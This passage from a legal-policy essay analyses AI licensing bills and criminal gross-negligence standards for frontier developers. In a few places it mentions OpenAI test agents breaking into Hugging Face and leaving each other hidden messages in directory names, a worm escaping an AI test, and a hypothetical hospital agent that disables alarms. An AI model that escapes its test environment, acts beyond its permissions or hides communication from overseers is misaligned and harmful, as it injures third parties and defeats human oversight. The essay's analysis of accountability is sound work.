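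Current federal policy is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers share models with the government before release. Forkast reports that in early September all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

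A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the most capable systems, pause work on the tier below, and then license what remains. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* says they introduced it on 3 September, but that day's press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill still had no number when the sponsors unveiled it on the 23rd.

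An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower because a model that only equals people at many things no longer counts. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

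The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

**The pause.** Work on advanced AI would stop at once and resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan cites, defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, the individual calculations that computers perform during training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

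6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta had therefore passed the proposed threshold almost fourfold two years before Sanders and Casar wrote the bill.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a company licence, called a charter, from the department. It would also need model authorisation, which means submitting its plans before developing a model and getting final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

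Certain company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison, as could individuals acting without a company. The company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets connected with the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a forced dissolution.

In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlicensed training is more like operating a reactor without a license. Under the Atomic Energy Act, wilfully doing so carries up to ten years in prison, unless the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Sanders and Casar would allow a sentence twice as long for a state of mind less culpable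 than wilfulness.

That state of mind is recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. For example, a chief executive might approve a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Her engineers then extend it, and it finishes at 1.2 × 10^25. If they warned her that the extension would probably exceed the threshold and she told them to continue, she was reckless. If nobody told her, she did not knowingly take the risk, though she may have supervised the run badly.

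The ban on superintelligence is harder to apply. Suppose a researcher tells the same executive there is a 5% chance that the next model will outperform people in most domains, and the executive goes ahead. A jury might call 5% substantial because so much is at stake. But it would first have to decide whether the finished model was superintelligent, and experts could easily disagree about which domains to count.

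The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several AI company employees support it, including an OpenAI safety researcher. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

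### Anthropic's draft and China's rules

Anthropic has been lobbying for a different bill, the draft AEGIS Act. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine a developer and its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The developer could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report a risk that a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whether through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

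This is closer to an audit requirement with an emergency power to stop a release than to a licence. The government would have to persuade a judge that a model was dangerous, rather than the developer having to prove it safe. If the evidence was inconclusive, the release would presumably go ahead, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill the same evidence could justify withholding approval. This difference may matter more than the exact risk threshold for models that nobody yet knows how to assess.

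China already requires companies to complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching many AI services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, this applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing works much like an authorisation, because officials review the material and the provider waits for the result. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

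A 2024 technical standard requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Providers also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The first category of risk on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and much of the rest concerns discrimination, commercial violations and individual rights. A model could pass and still be good at breaking into computers. The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. China's experience shows that a state can process hundreds of applications against a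 written standard, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator could recognise a catastrophic risk.

### How a licence changes the criminal case

Without a licensing law, a prosecutor who wants to convict a careless developer usually has to prove what a careful one would have done, how far the defendant fell short, and often that this caused the harm. Where the law requires a licence, the prosecutor can charge the company with acting without one, and has to prove only that it carried out the activity and had no licence. The company can be convicted even if nobody was harmed and the model turned out to be safe.

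English law makes the prosecutor's task even easier. In *R v Edwards* (1975), a case about selling alcohol without a licence, the Court of Appeal held that the defendant had to prove he had one. This is reasonable because a licence holder can easily produce the document.

Most frontier developers would presumably apply for a licence, so the offence would mainly affect those who tried to avoid the system. For everyone else, the licence conditions would matter more, and they could turn a vague duty to take care into specific instructions.

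A company licence could have required OpenAI to stop any cybersecurity test after suspicious network activity and restart only when a named manager had approved a written review. No such condition existed in June 2026. If it had, the prosecution would have had a written rule to compare with the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, and would not have needed experts to argue about normal practice in a young industry.

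Breaking a licence condition would not automatically amount to gross negligence. A company that filed its review a day late would have broken a condition, but hardly anyone would think it deserved a manslaughter charge. Compliance would not always be a complete defence either. American courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. A developer that knew its licence conditions did not cover a serious danger could not safely rely on having met them.

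The timing of authorisation also matters. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law that required authorisation only before public release would not have covered that test. The Sanders–Casar bill requires plans before development and monitoring throughout a system's life, so in principle it could cover internal tests, as could an ordinary company licence with rules about testing.

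Criminal law also needs clear wording, because people must be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. US courts can strike down a criminal statute as too vague. A threshold of 10^25 operations is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it doesn't directly measure danger. A ban on models that can "deceive humans" addresses danger directly, but it is unclear how much deception would count. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The objection has some force, since Sanders's office promoted the bill by quoting the secret messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other. The objection would be weaker if the department turned the list into precise tests before anyone could face prosecution.

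### Is there anything to test against?

An engineer cannot honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, and neither could a regulator. The FDA can judge a drug by what happened to thousands of patients in a trial, and the pill that goes on sale is the same as the one tested. A model behaves differently depending on its instructions, its tools and the other agents it works with, and its users may discover abilities that the testers missed. This unpredictability, which Anderljung and colleagues gave as a reason to regulate, would hamper the regulator just as much as the developer.

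Supporters of licensing can reply that uncertainty should count against the applicant. The FDA, for example, does not have to prove a medicine harmful to keep it off the market. But if no developer could produce convincing evidence of safety, licensing would amount to a ban. Legislators who want a ban should say so openly, as Sanders and Casar do for superintelligence.

A company licence avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what a model might do, because inspectors can check whether test environments are properly isolated, whether thieves could steal a model's weights, and whether staff respond to alerts. A good precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1987 order to shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after operators were found sleeping on duty. Authorising a model has to rely on weaker evidence, at least until testing improves.

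The lack of an agreed test would also leave more room for politics. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet-level department could politicise decisions about which systems may proceed. It also doubts the government's competence, citing losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, though it concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. The political worry is stronger, because the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. To make political pressure harder, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission five members with fixed terms, no more than three from the same party. It could set up an AI regulator the same way. Anthropic's draft would leave the final decision to a judge.

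### Thresholds that age

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of capability every year, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that once needed 10^25 operations would need about 1.6 × 10^23 and could fall far below the law's threshold.

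As hardware gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and the threshold will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators would then spend time reviewing ordinary products, while a smaller, cleverly trained model might escape review.

Legislators can let a regulator update the compute threshold. Hawley's bill starts at 10^26 operations but allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition by rule. Criminal law can accommodate this kind of change. American officials regularly add substances to the list of illegal drugs, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general do so temporarily. Developers would still need notice of each change before it took effect, particularly during months-long training runs.

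### Protecting the incumbents

Critics were suspicious in 2023 when the head of the leading AI company asked the government to license AI companies. An established firm can pay for lawyers and evaluators, and withstand a long wait for approval, more easily than a new competitor can. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the resulting market concentration would also be a safety problem. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them.

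A high threshold would exempt most small companies, because they do not train models that large. Altman asked for this in his testimony, saying he did not want to hold back start-ups or open-source developers. The companies most at risk would be those just below the frontier, which are also the most likely to challenge the leaders. They are large enough to need a licence but have less money than OpenAI or Google to spend on getting one.

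The government could reduce newcomers' costs. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first one. An AI regulator could do the same and publish its test methods so that newcomers would not have to develop their own. These measures would not remove the advantage of experience or stop incumbents from lobbying for rules that suit their existing methods. But the Sanders–Casar pause would affect the leading companies first, so it is hard to see that bill as favoring them.

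### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off when the model loses its authorisation. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, so withdrawing authorisation for that model now would achieve very little.

The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing is incompatible with open development, because people can retrain a general-purpose model for almost any use and its developer cannot guarantee that it will remain safe once others have the weights. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would in effect forbid publication. The most powerful models would then belong to a few companies and governments, which Howard considered a greater danger. He preferred to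 regulate what people do with models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that licensing could keep capable models from people who would misuse them, since the cost of building such models keeps falling. They wanted more effort spent on defending likely targets.

Regulating use works reasonably well when there is an identifiable user to punish and the harm is limited, but poorly when a model could help one anonymous person cause a disaster. That published weights cannot be recalled is also a reason to review them carefully beforehand. A licensing law could require stricter tests for publishing a model than for offering it as a service that the developer can shut down. These could include tests in which experts retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Most open models would fall below a high threshold and need no review. However, a US licensing law would not stop foreign developers from publishing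 weights that Americans could download.

The Sanders–Casar bill would require authorisation to distribute qualifying advanced models, according to Tom's Guide, so it could affect the websites that distribute models as well as the companies that train them. Hugging Face, which hosts copies of Llama 3.1, might need permission to keep offering a model that people had been downloading for two years, unless the law exempted models that were already public.

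## What gross negligence means for a model developer

No frontier developer works under a licence yet, so a court asked to punish one for carelessness would have to rely on the general law of fault. That law distinguishes several degrees of carelessness by how far the defendant fell short of reasonable care and whether they knew of the danger.

### Ordinary negligence

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, regardless of what the defendant thought was safe. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that AI developers cannot plead ignorance of a technique that others commonly use, but they do not have to adopt research that few people rely on yet.

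The American judge Learned Hand turned the idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that drifted away and sank while its attendant was ashore. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a model is ready for release, but the developer's safety team wants two more weeks to find out whether users could trick it into attacking hospital networks. The delay would cost $30 million in lost revenue. The team thinks there is a 2% chance that the model, if released now, will cause an attack costing $4 billion, and that testing and repairs would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The expected loss that the delay prevents is:

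(0.02 − 0.005) × $4 billion = $60 million

This is twice the cost of waiting, so it would be negligent to release the model now.

The burden (B) should include what other people lose by waiting. If the delay deprived users of benefits worth $50 million, B would rise to $80 million and an immediate release would be reasonable. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for frontier models partly because it takes more account of these benefits than other liability rules do.

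The answer depends almost entirely on P. If we ignore the benefits to users, it changes when the reduction in risk is less than 0.75 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the danger of a new model that precisely. American juries rarely make this calculation anyway. Judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

The formula also doesn't measure how bad the negligence was. One could measure that by comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent, so that skipping a $1 million check would be much worse than refusing a $30 million delay if either would have prevented the same $60 million loss. But this doesn't work for very unlikely disasters, because criminal law generally requires a risk that is obvious or substantial. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $100 million, which is enough to justify the delay,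 but few people would call a risk that small obvious.

### Gross negligence in civil cases

Choi defines gross negligence as the failure to use even slight care. California courts also accept a second definition, an extreme departure from what a reasonably careful person would do. The second makes more sense for frontier developers, because a company with a hundred safety researchers has taken some care but may have done nothing about the one danger that mattered.

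In civil cases, a finding of gross negligence mostly affects money and contracts. In 2007 the California Supreme Court considered the death of a disabled girl who had drowned at a city swimming camp. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability, but the court held that such a form could not excuse gross negligence. The same rule could apply to an AI company that limits its liability in its terms of service.

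English civil law has been more sceptical of the category. In 1843 the judge Baron Rolfe said that gross negligence was just negligence with a "vituperative epithet" attached.

### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal law that many US states have followed at least in part. Section 2.02 defines two kinds of fault that matter here:

- A person acts **recklessly** if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation.
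- A person acts **negligently** if they should be aware of such a risk, and their failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in their situation.

Recklessness and negligence involve the same risk and both require a gross deviation, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A release manager who reads a report of a lethal flaw and ignores it may be reckless, while one who never opens the report may be negligent. Because the Code's negligence requires a gross deviation, it is much more serious than ordinary negligence, and many lawyers call it gross or criminal negligence.

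The Model Penal Code treats a reckless killing as manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and a negligent killing as a third-degree felony, according to H2O, a library of free legal casebooks. If a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a legislature that wanted to punish AI developers for negligence would have to say so in the statute.

The Code also does not punish a failure to act unless the law imposed a duty to act. A prosecutor could avoid this requirement by charging a developer with releasing a dangerous model, which is an act. But if the charge is only that someone failed to run a test or stop an experiment, the prosecutor must show that the law required them to do so.

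It is hard to say how much worse than ordinary carelessness the conduct must be. H2O describes the difference as "some kind of plus factor" and cites *People v. Cabrera* (2008). A 17-year-old driver in New York took a bend much too fast and crashed, killing three of his passengers. The state's highest court threw out his conviction for criminally negligent homicide because speeding alone was not blameworthy enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that slightly exceeded a testing limit would not automatically be criminally negligent, even if people died.

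The Code's drafters deliberately left courts to decide which of a defendant's characteristics the "reasonable person" shares. *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law* (Vitiello, 2010) finds that courts have been inconsistent. Choi suggests that the law might expect a model builder to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect less of an analyst who cleans the data. An executive who approves releases may have no technical training, and it seems fairest to expect such a person to ask the experts and listen to their answers.

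### Manslaughter in England

The leading English case on gross negligence manslaughter is *R v Adomako* (1994). Dr Adomako was the anaesthetist in an eye operation when the patient's oxygen tube came loose. He did not realise what had happened, and about nine minutes later the patient's heart stopped. An expert witness said that a competent anaesthetist would have noticed within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld his conviction, although nobody had shown that he knew of the danger.

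The Court of Appeal restated the offence in 2017, and the case note *Zaman, Regina v* sets out its version. The prosecution must prove that:

1. the defendant owed the dead person a duty of care;
2. the defendant broke that duty;
3. a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen an "obvious and serious" risk of death;
4. the breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it;
5. the breach was bad enough to be criminal.

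This offence applies only where there is a risk of death. It would not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which killed nobody, however careless a company was.

The fifth element is circular, since jurors decide whether the conduct was a crime by asking whether it was bad enough to be one. In *Regina v S* (2015), the defendant pointed a gun at someone a short distance away and pulled the trigger. Jurors can use common sense to judge how careless that is, but most would not know how many failed tests a responsible AI company would tolerate.

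### The test nobody ran

In February 2012 an optometrist in Ipswich, Honey Rose, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test and recorded no concerns. Photographs taken that morning showed that his optic nerve was swollen. According to an expert, any competent optometrist would have sent him to hospital urgently. Five months later Vincent died of a build-up of fluid in the brain. Surgeons could have treated it at any time before he suddenly became ill. The Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) explains that optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, partly to detect life-threatening problems.

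A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter, and she received a two-year suspended sentence, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. *Rose v Regina* quotes the court's holding that courts must judge knowledge and risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach". They imagine a reasonable optometrist with only the information the defendant had, and disregard what she would have learned by doing her job properly.

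The court ruled this way because otherwise, Sir Brian Leveson said, health workers would be guilty of manslaughter for leaving out routine blood and eye tests that would have revealed a fatal condition nobody had reason to suspect (AOP, *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose*, 2017). Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, points out that this subtly changes the *Adomako* test, because the risk must have been obvious, and it is not enough that it ought to have been obvious. The same rule applies in health and safety cases, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017).

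Under *Rose*, an AI developer's staff may be safer from conviction because they were less careful, which is an awkward result. Suppose two companies train similar models. One tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, finds that it can, and releases it anyway. The other releases its model without running the test. If each model then helps a poisoner kill someone, the first company's staff have left a written record of an obvious risk, while the second company's staff can argue that they had no such information.

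Skipping a test is not always a defence, though. The decision in Rose's case depended on Vincent having no symptoms at the time of his appointment. A developer may have the equivalent of symptoms, such as an earlier model with the same dangerous ability or a warning from an outside researcher. The defendant in *Zaman* had such a warning. He ran a restaurant and had switched to a cheaper ingredient that contained peanuts. He kept using it after one customer had an allergic reaction, and about three weeks later another customer died. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction three months after it had quashed Rose's.

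American law partly addresses deliberate ignorance. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is not. An executive who cancels a test because she is almost sure the model will fail therefore cannot claim ignorance. This rule does not cover an executive who cancels the test because she is busy and has not thought about the result. The Code's definition of negligence might cover her, but it also refers to "the circumstances known to" the defendant, so her lawyers could make an argument much like Rose's.

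### A duty to test

Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to run certain tests, but they would also have to specify the consequences of not running them. A duty alone would not be enough, because Rose already had a legal duty to examine Vincent's eyes and still won her appeal.

One option is to make it an offence to release a model without running a required test, much like the offence of operating without a licence. But if people died, the penalty might seem much too small. A stronger option is to tell courts to assume that the developer knew whatever the missing test would have shown. This would reverse *Rose* for AI developers and allow a manslaughter conviction.

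Leveson's worry about routine tests is less serious here. Optometrists do a great many eye tests and hardly ever find a fatal disease, whereas a frontier developer releases a few major models a year and would test them for specific, catastrophic abilities. The law could also limit the stronger rule to people who deliberately skipped the test, so that nobody would risk a manslaughter charge because a clerical mistake left one test off a list.

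In Vincent's case the photographs survived, so experts could see what Rose had missed. After an AI disaster, investigators could likewise run a test the developer had failed to run, but only if the developer had kept an exact copy of the model and the software around it. They would have to run the test as the rules required at the time, because a better test invented later would be weak evidence of what the developer should have known.

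Ramakrishnan supports outside oversight for a related reason. He warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new risks, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure they investigate anyway. A company cannot protect itself by choosing not to look for risks if tests are compulsory and someone else checks that they were done.

### Where the standard could come from

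A duty to test covers only dangers that someone has thought to test for. For other dangers, a court needs to know what a careful developer would have done, and it can look in four main places.

Courts consider industry custom but do not treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had no such radios at the time, but Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Choi applies the same rule to AI.

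Relying on custom is especially risky when there are only a few competitors. If one laboratory shortens its testing to release a model sooner, the others may follow, making the shorter period normal within a year. Custom would probably help the defence more in a criminal case than in a civil one, since it is hard to call something a gross deviation if every other company does it.

A prosecutor could compare what a company did with what it promised in **its own safety framework**. This standard is specific and the company wrote it, but it rewards weak promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that helps with more than 2% of attempted cyberattacks, then releases one that helps with 3%. A competitor promises only to take "appropriate measures" and releases a model that helps with 10%. The first company has broken its promise, while the second may not have, even though its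 model is far more dangerous.

Frameworks are still good evidence of what a company knew. A developer that has published a page about the danger of cyberattacks cannot easily claim that it never thought of them. The law could treat a framework as evidence of awareness and take the minimum level of care from another source. Courts should also check when the company last changed the document, and ask for an explanation if, for example, it raised a limit from 2% to 5% the week before launch.

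A legislature can set the minimum standard of care directly by statute. In American civil law, breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic rule, can itself prove negligence. But laws take years to write and soon go out of date, and the new American laws leave developers to write most of their own frameworks. A court that looked to one of these laws for a standard would therefore mostly find the company's own promises.

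Official guidance is not specific enough either. Choi cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists broad goals such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and limits to "human judgment". According to the framework itself, experts do not agree on how to measure these goals reliably.

**A professional standard.** Sharma proposes that courts judge AI engineers by the customs of their profession, including responsible minority views. Choi says this standard is arguably a better fit for AI than a single idea of reasonableness, because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are best. The case for it is weaker to the extent that developers already use similar methods, and he sees some signs that they do. Experts would have to explain in court what the industry really does, and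 developers could try different methods while the field is young. But a developer could probably find a respectable expert to defend almost any decision about a new model.

Choi also suggests listing the worst practices in AI development, as public bodies have begun to do for computer security. This could be the most useful approach for criminal law, because gross negligence requires agreement only about what no competent person would do, not about the best way to test a model. Researchers who disagree on most other questions could probably agree that nobody should test a hacking agent on a network with an unmonitored route to the internet.

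### Can anyone foresee what a model will do?

Some criminal lawyers think AI causes a deeper problem, whichever standard a court chooses. They call it "negligence failure": an AI system does harm, but the usual ingredients of negligence do not lead to any human being. The argument, which they developed mainly for self-driving cars, goes roughly like this:

1. A person is criminally negligent only if they took a risk that they foresaw or should have foreseen.
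2. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and then meet situations that nobody planned for. Often even their designers cannot explain a particular decision.
3. A designer may therefore foresee only that something, somewhere, might go wrong.
4. That is true of every machine. If it were enough for a conviction, the law would be punishing people for accidents without proof of fault.
5. So in many cases no one is criminally negligent, even though someone has died.

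The second step is true, and OpenAI would have had trouble predicting that its agents would leave messages for each other in directory names. The third step is the weakest, because people can often foresee a class of harm without foreseeing the particular act. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open does not know whom the tiger will attack, or when. Choi likewise says that in civil law, it does not matter exactly how the harm came about if the developer should have foreseen its general nature.

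Deciding how broadly to describe the class is harder. "Something might go wrong" is too vague to guide anyone, while "agents will steal these 14 credentials" is so specific that nobody could ever be guilty. A fair description lies in between, such as "agents that we have trained to hack may attack real computers if their test environment leaks." That danger was known by 2026. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a computer worm escaping from an AI test.

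The objection is stronger for the driver of a self-driving car, who did not build the system and cannot run experiments on it. Developers can test a model, limit its tools or keep it off the internet, and they know better than anyone how unpredictable it is. An unpredictable model calls for more care, as an unstable explosive does. But some harms will be of a kind no one had thought of, and for those the objection succeeds. A civil court might still order compensation, but there would be no good case for punishing anybody.

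Ramakrishnan proposes that in civil cases, if a model does something very like a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of how the developer had been careless. This would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside the company. It would be a poor rule for a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove the defendant's fault beyond reasonable doubt.

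### The Titan submersible

The *Titan* submersible is a useful test of these definitions because its designers were also trying something new with very little oversight. It imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The pilot, Stockton Rush, was chief executive of OceanGate, which owned the vessel.

Most submersibles that go as deep as OceanGate's did have a spherical hull made of steel or titanium. OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder and never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its design assumed, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The company relied on an acoustic system to warn the pilot in time to surface, but had not tested whether the warning would come early enough.

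There had been many other warnings. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* says Rush insisted on carbon fibre despite failed tests on models and opposition from the industry. In January 2018, Rush told David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, that "there has to be some confidence in senior management", as quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. Lochridge later testified that OceanGate fired him for raising safety concerns. The Jerusalem Post reports that people heard a loud bang as the *Titan* came up from a dive in 2022, but that the company kept using it. OceanGate also skipped the standard practice of having the vessel independently reviewed, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

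Rush never faced charges, so no court has decided how to classify his conduct. A US Coast Guard board concluded that he "exhibited negligence" that contributed to the other four deaths. If he had lived, the board would have recommended that the Department of Justice consider a criminal investigation. Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible* lists "seaman's manslaughter" among the possible charges, a federal crime committed when a ship's officer causes a death through negligence. Several federal courts have held that ordinary negligence is enough for this crime, though a judge in California required gross negligence in a case about a fatal fire on a dive boat. The board's finding therefore does not establish whether Rush was grossly negligent.

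The evidence of gross negligence looks strong. He departed from established engineering practice, people who understood the danger warned him, and a hull failure at that depth would obviously kill everyone aboard. Recklessness is less certain, because the prosecution would have to prove that he was aware of a substantial risk. The warnings suggest that he was, but he got into the submersible himself, which suggests that he did not believe them.

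The US National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had not tested the *Titan* adequately and did not know it was damaged (Fatimah, 2025, *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*). That ignorance probably would not help a defendant under *Rose*, because the danger of taking an unproven hull 3,800 metres under the sea is obvious without a test result. A healthy-looking child at a routine eye test presents no such obvious danger. An untested AI model could resemble either case, depending on its abilities and what people use it for.

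American prosecutors still use the seaman's manslaughter law. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. In May 2026 prosecutors charged the companies that operated the ship with offences including misconduct or neglect by ship officers causing death. They allege that the companies had known for years that the ship was using an unsuitable fuel pump. One of the companies, Synergy, calls the allegations baseless and says the pump had nothing to do with the crash, according to CBS News' *Federal prosecutors charge operator of ship in Baltimore's Key Bridge collapse*.

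An AI case would probably be harder to prove than OceanGate's, because engineers have known for decades how to check the strength of a hull but have no equally reliable test for a frontier model.

### Three versions of one release

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that maintains hospital computer networks. Because of a flaw, the agent sometimes shuts down other programs when it gets stuck on a long task, including those that sound patient alarms. One night it does this in an intensive care unit. A patient stops breathing, no alarm sounds, and he dies. The agent, the flaw and the death are the same in each of the following cases.

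**An unknown flaw.** The developer ran every test that the law and good practice required, but none lasted long enough to reveal the flaw. The patient's family might still win a civil case if longer tests would have cost little and the developer knew that hospitals would leave the agent running for days. Prosecutors would have no good criminal case, because the developer looked for dangers properly and had no reason to suspect this one.

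**A flaw reported and dismissed.** Now suppose a tester did run a longer simulation, and the agent shut down the alarms in 3 out of 200 runs. She reported this to the release manager, who replied that the simulation was unrealistic and released the agent on time. At that rate of 1.5%, the agent would shut down alarms about 30 times a month if hospitals gave it 2,000 long tasks a month.

If the manager thought the tester might be right, he knowingly took a serious risk with other people's lives and was probably reckless. If he honestly believed she was wrong, he was not reckless, but he could still have been criminally negligent. That would depend partly on whether he had checked the simulation with someone who understood it or just didn't want to hear about a problem two days before launch.

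**The manager skips a required test.** This time nobody has seen the flaw. The law requires a long simulation before release, which would have revealed the flaw, but the manager cancels it because it would delay the launch by a week.

In the United States, he was probably criminally negligent, because the test was meant to find faults that could kill patients. He might even have been reckless, if he realised how dangerous an untested agent could be in a hospital. In England, he has a strong defence under *Rose*, particularly if earlier versions had worked safely. The prosecution would have to show that using any untested agent in intensive care was obviously dangerous, much like diving in an untested hull.

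| Case | Ordinary negligence | Criminal negligence (Model Penal Code) | Recklessness (Model Penal Code) | Manslaughter (England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | Possible | No | No | No |
| Flaw reported and dismissed | Yes | Probably | Depends on what he believed | Probably |
| Required test skipped | Yes | Probably | Possible | Doubtful under *Rose* |

The English result in the third case is hard to defend. To save a week, the manager broke a rule designed to prevent this kind of death. He should not be better off than the manager who at least allowed the tester to find the flaw.

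### What a workable definition needs

A law on gross negligence in AI development would need to settle several things that the present law leaves open:

- **The decision.** It should apply to specific decisions, such as releasing a model or continuing a test after an alert, and give someone a legal duty to take care over each of them.
- **The harm.** English manslaughter covers only deaths. A new offence could also include serious injuries and major damage to essential services, but it should name them. The prosecution would have to prove that this class of harm was foreseeable, without having to show that anyone could have predicted the model's exact behaviour.
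- **Knowledge.** The court should consider what the defendant knew at the time, together with what any test that they deliberately skipped would have shown.
- **The minimum level of care.** This should come from published rules, including a list of practices that no competent developer would use. A company's own framework could show what it knew, but weak promises should not lower the minimum.
- **The seriousness of the failure.** Missing a deadline or slightly exceeding a limit should not be enough. Stronger signs would be ignoring a specific warning without investigating it, or switching off a safeguard to save time.
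- **Good reasons.** A defendant should be able to show that the risk was worth taking, for example because a delay would have left hospitals exposed to an attack that the model could prevent. Written reasons from before the release should carry more weight than an explanation invented afterwards.

The core of the definition might read: "A person responsible for releasing or testing a model is grossly negligent if they fall far below the published minimum of care and so create, without good reason, a substantial risk of death or other listed harm. This applies only if they knew about the risk, should have recognised it, or chose to skip a required test that would have revealed it."

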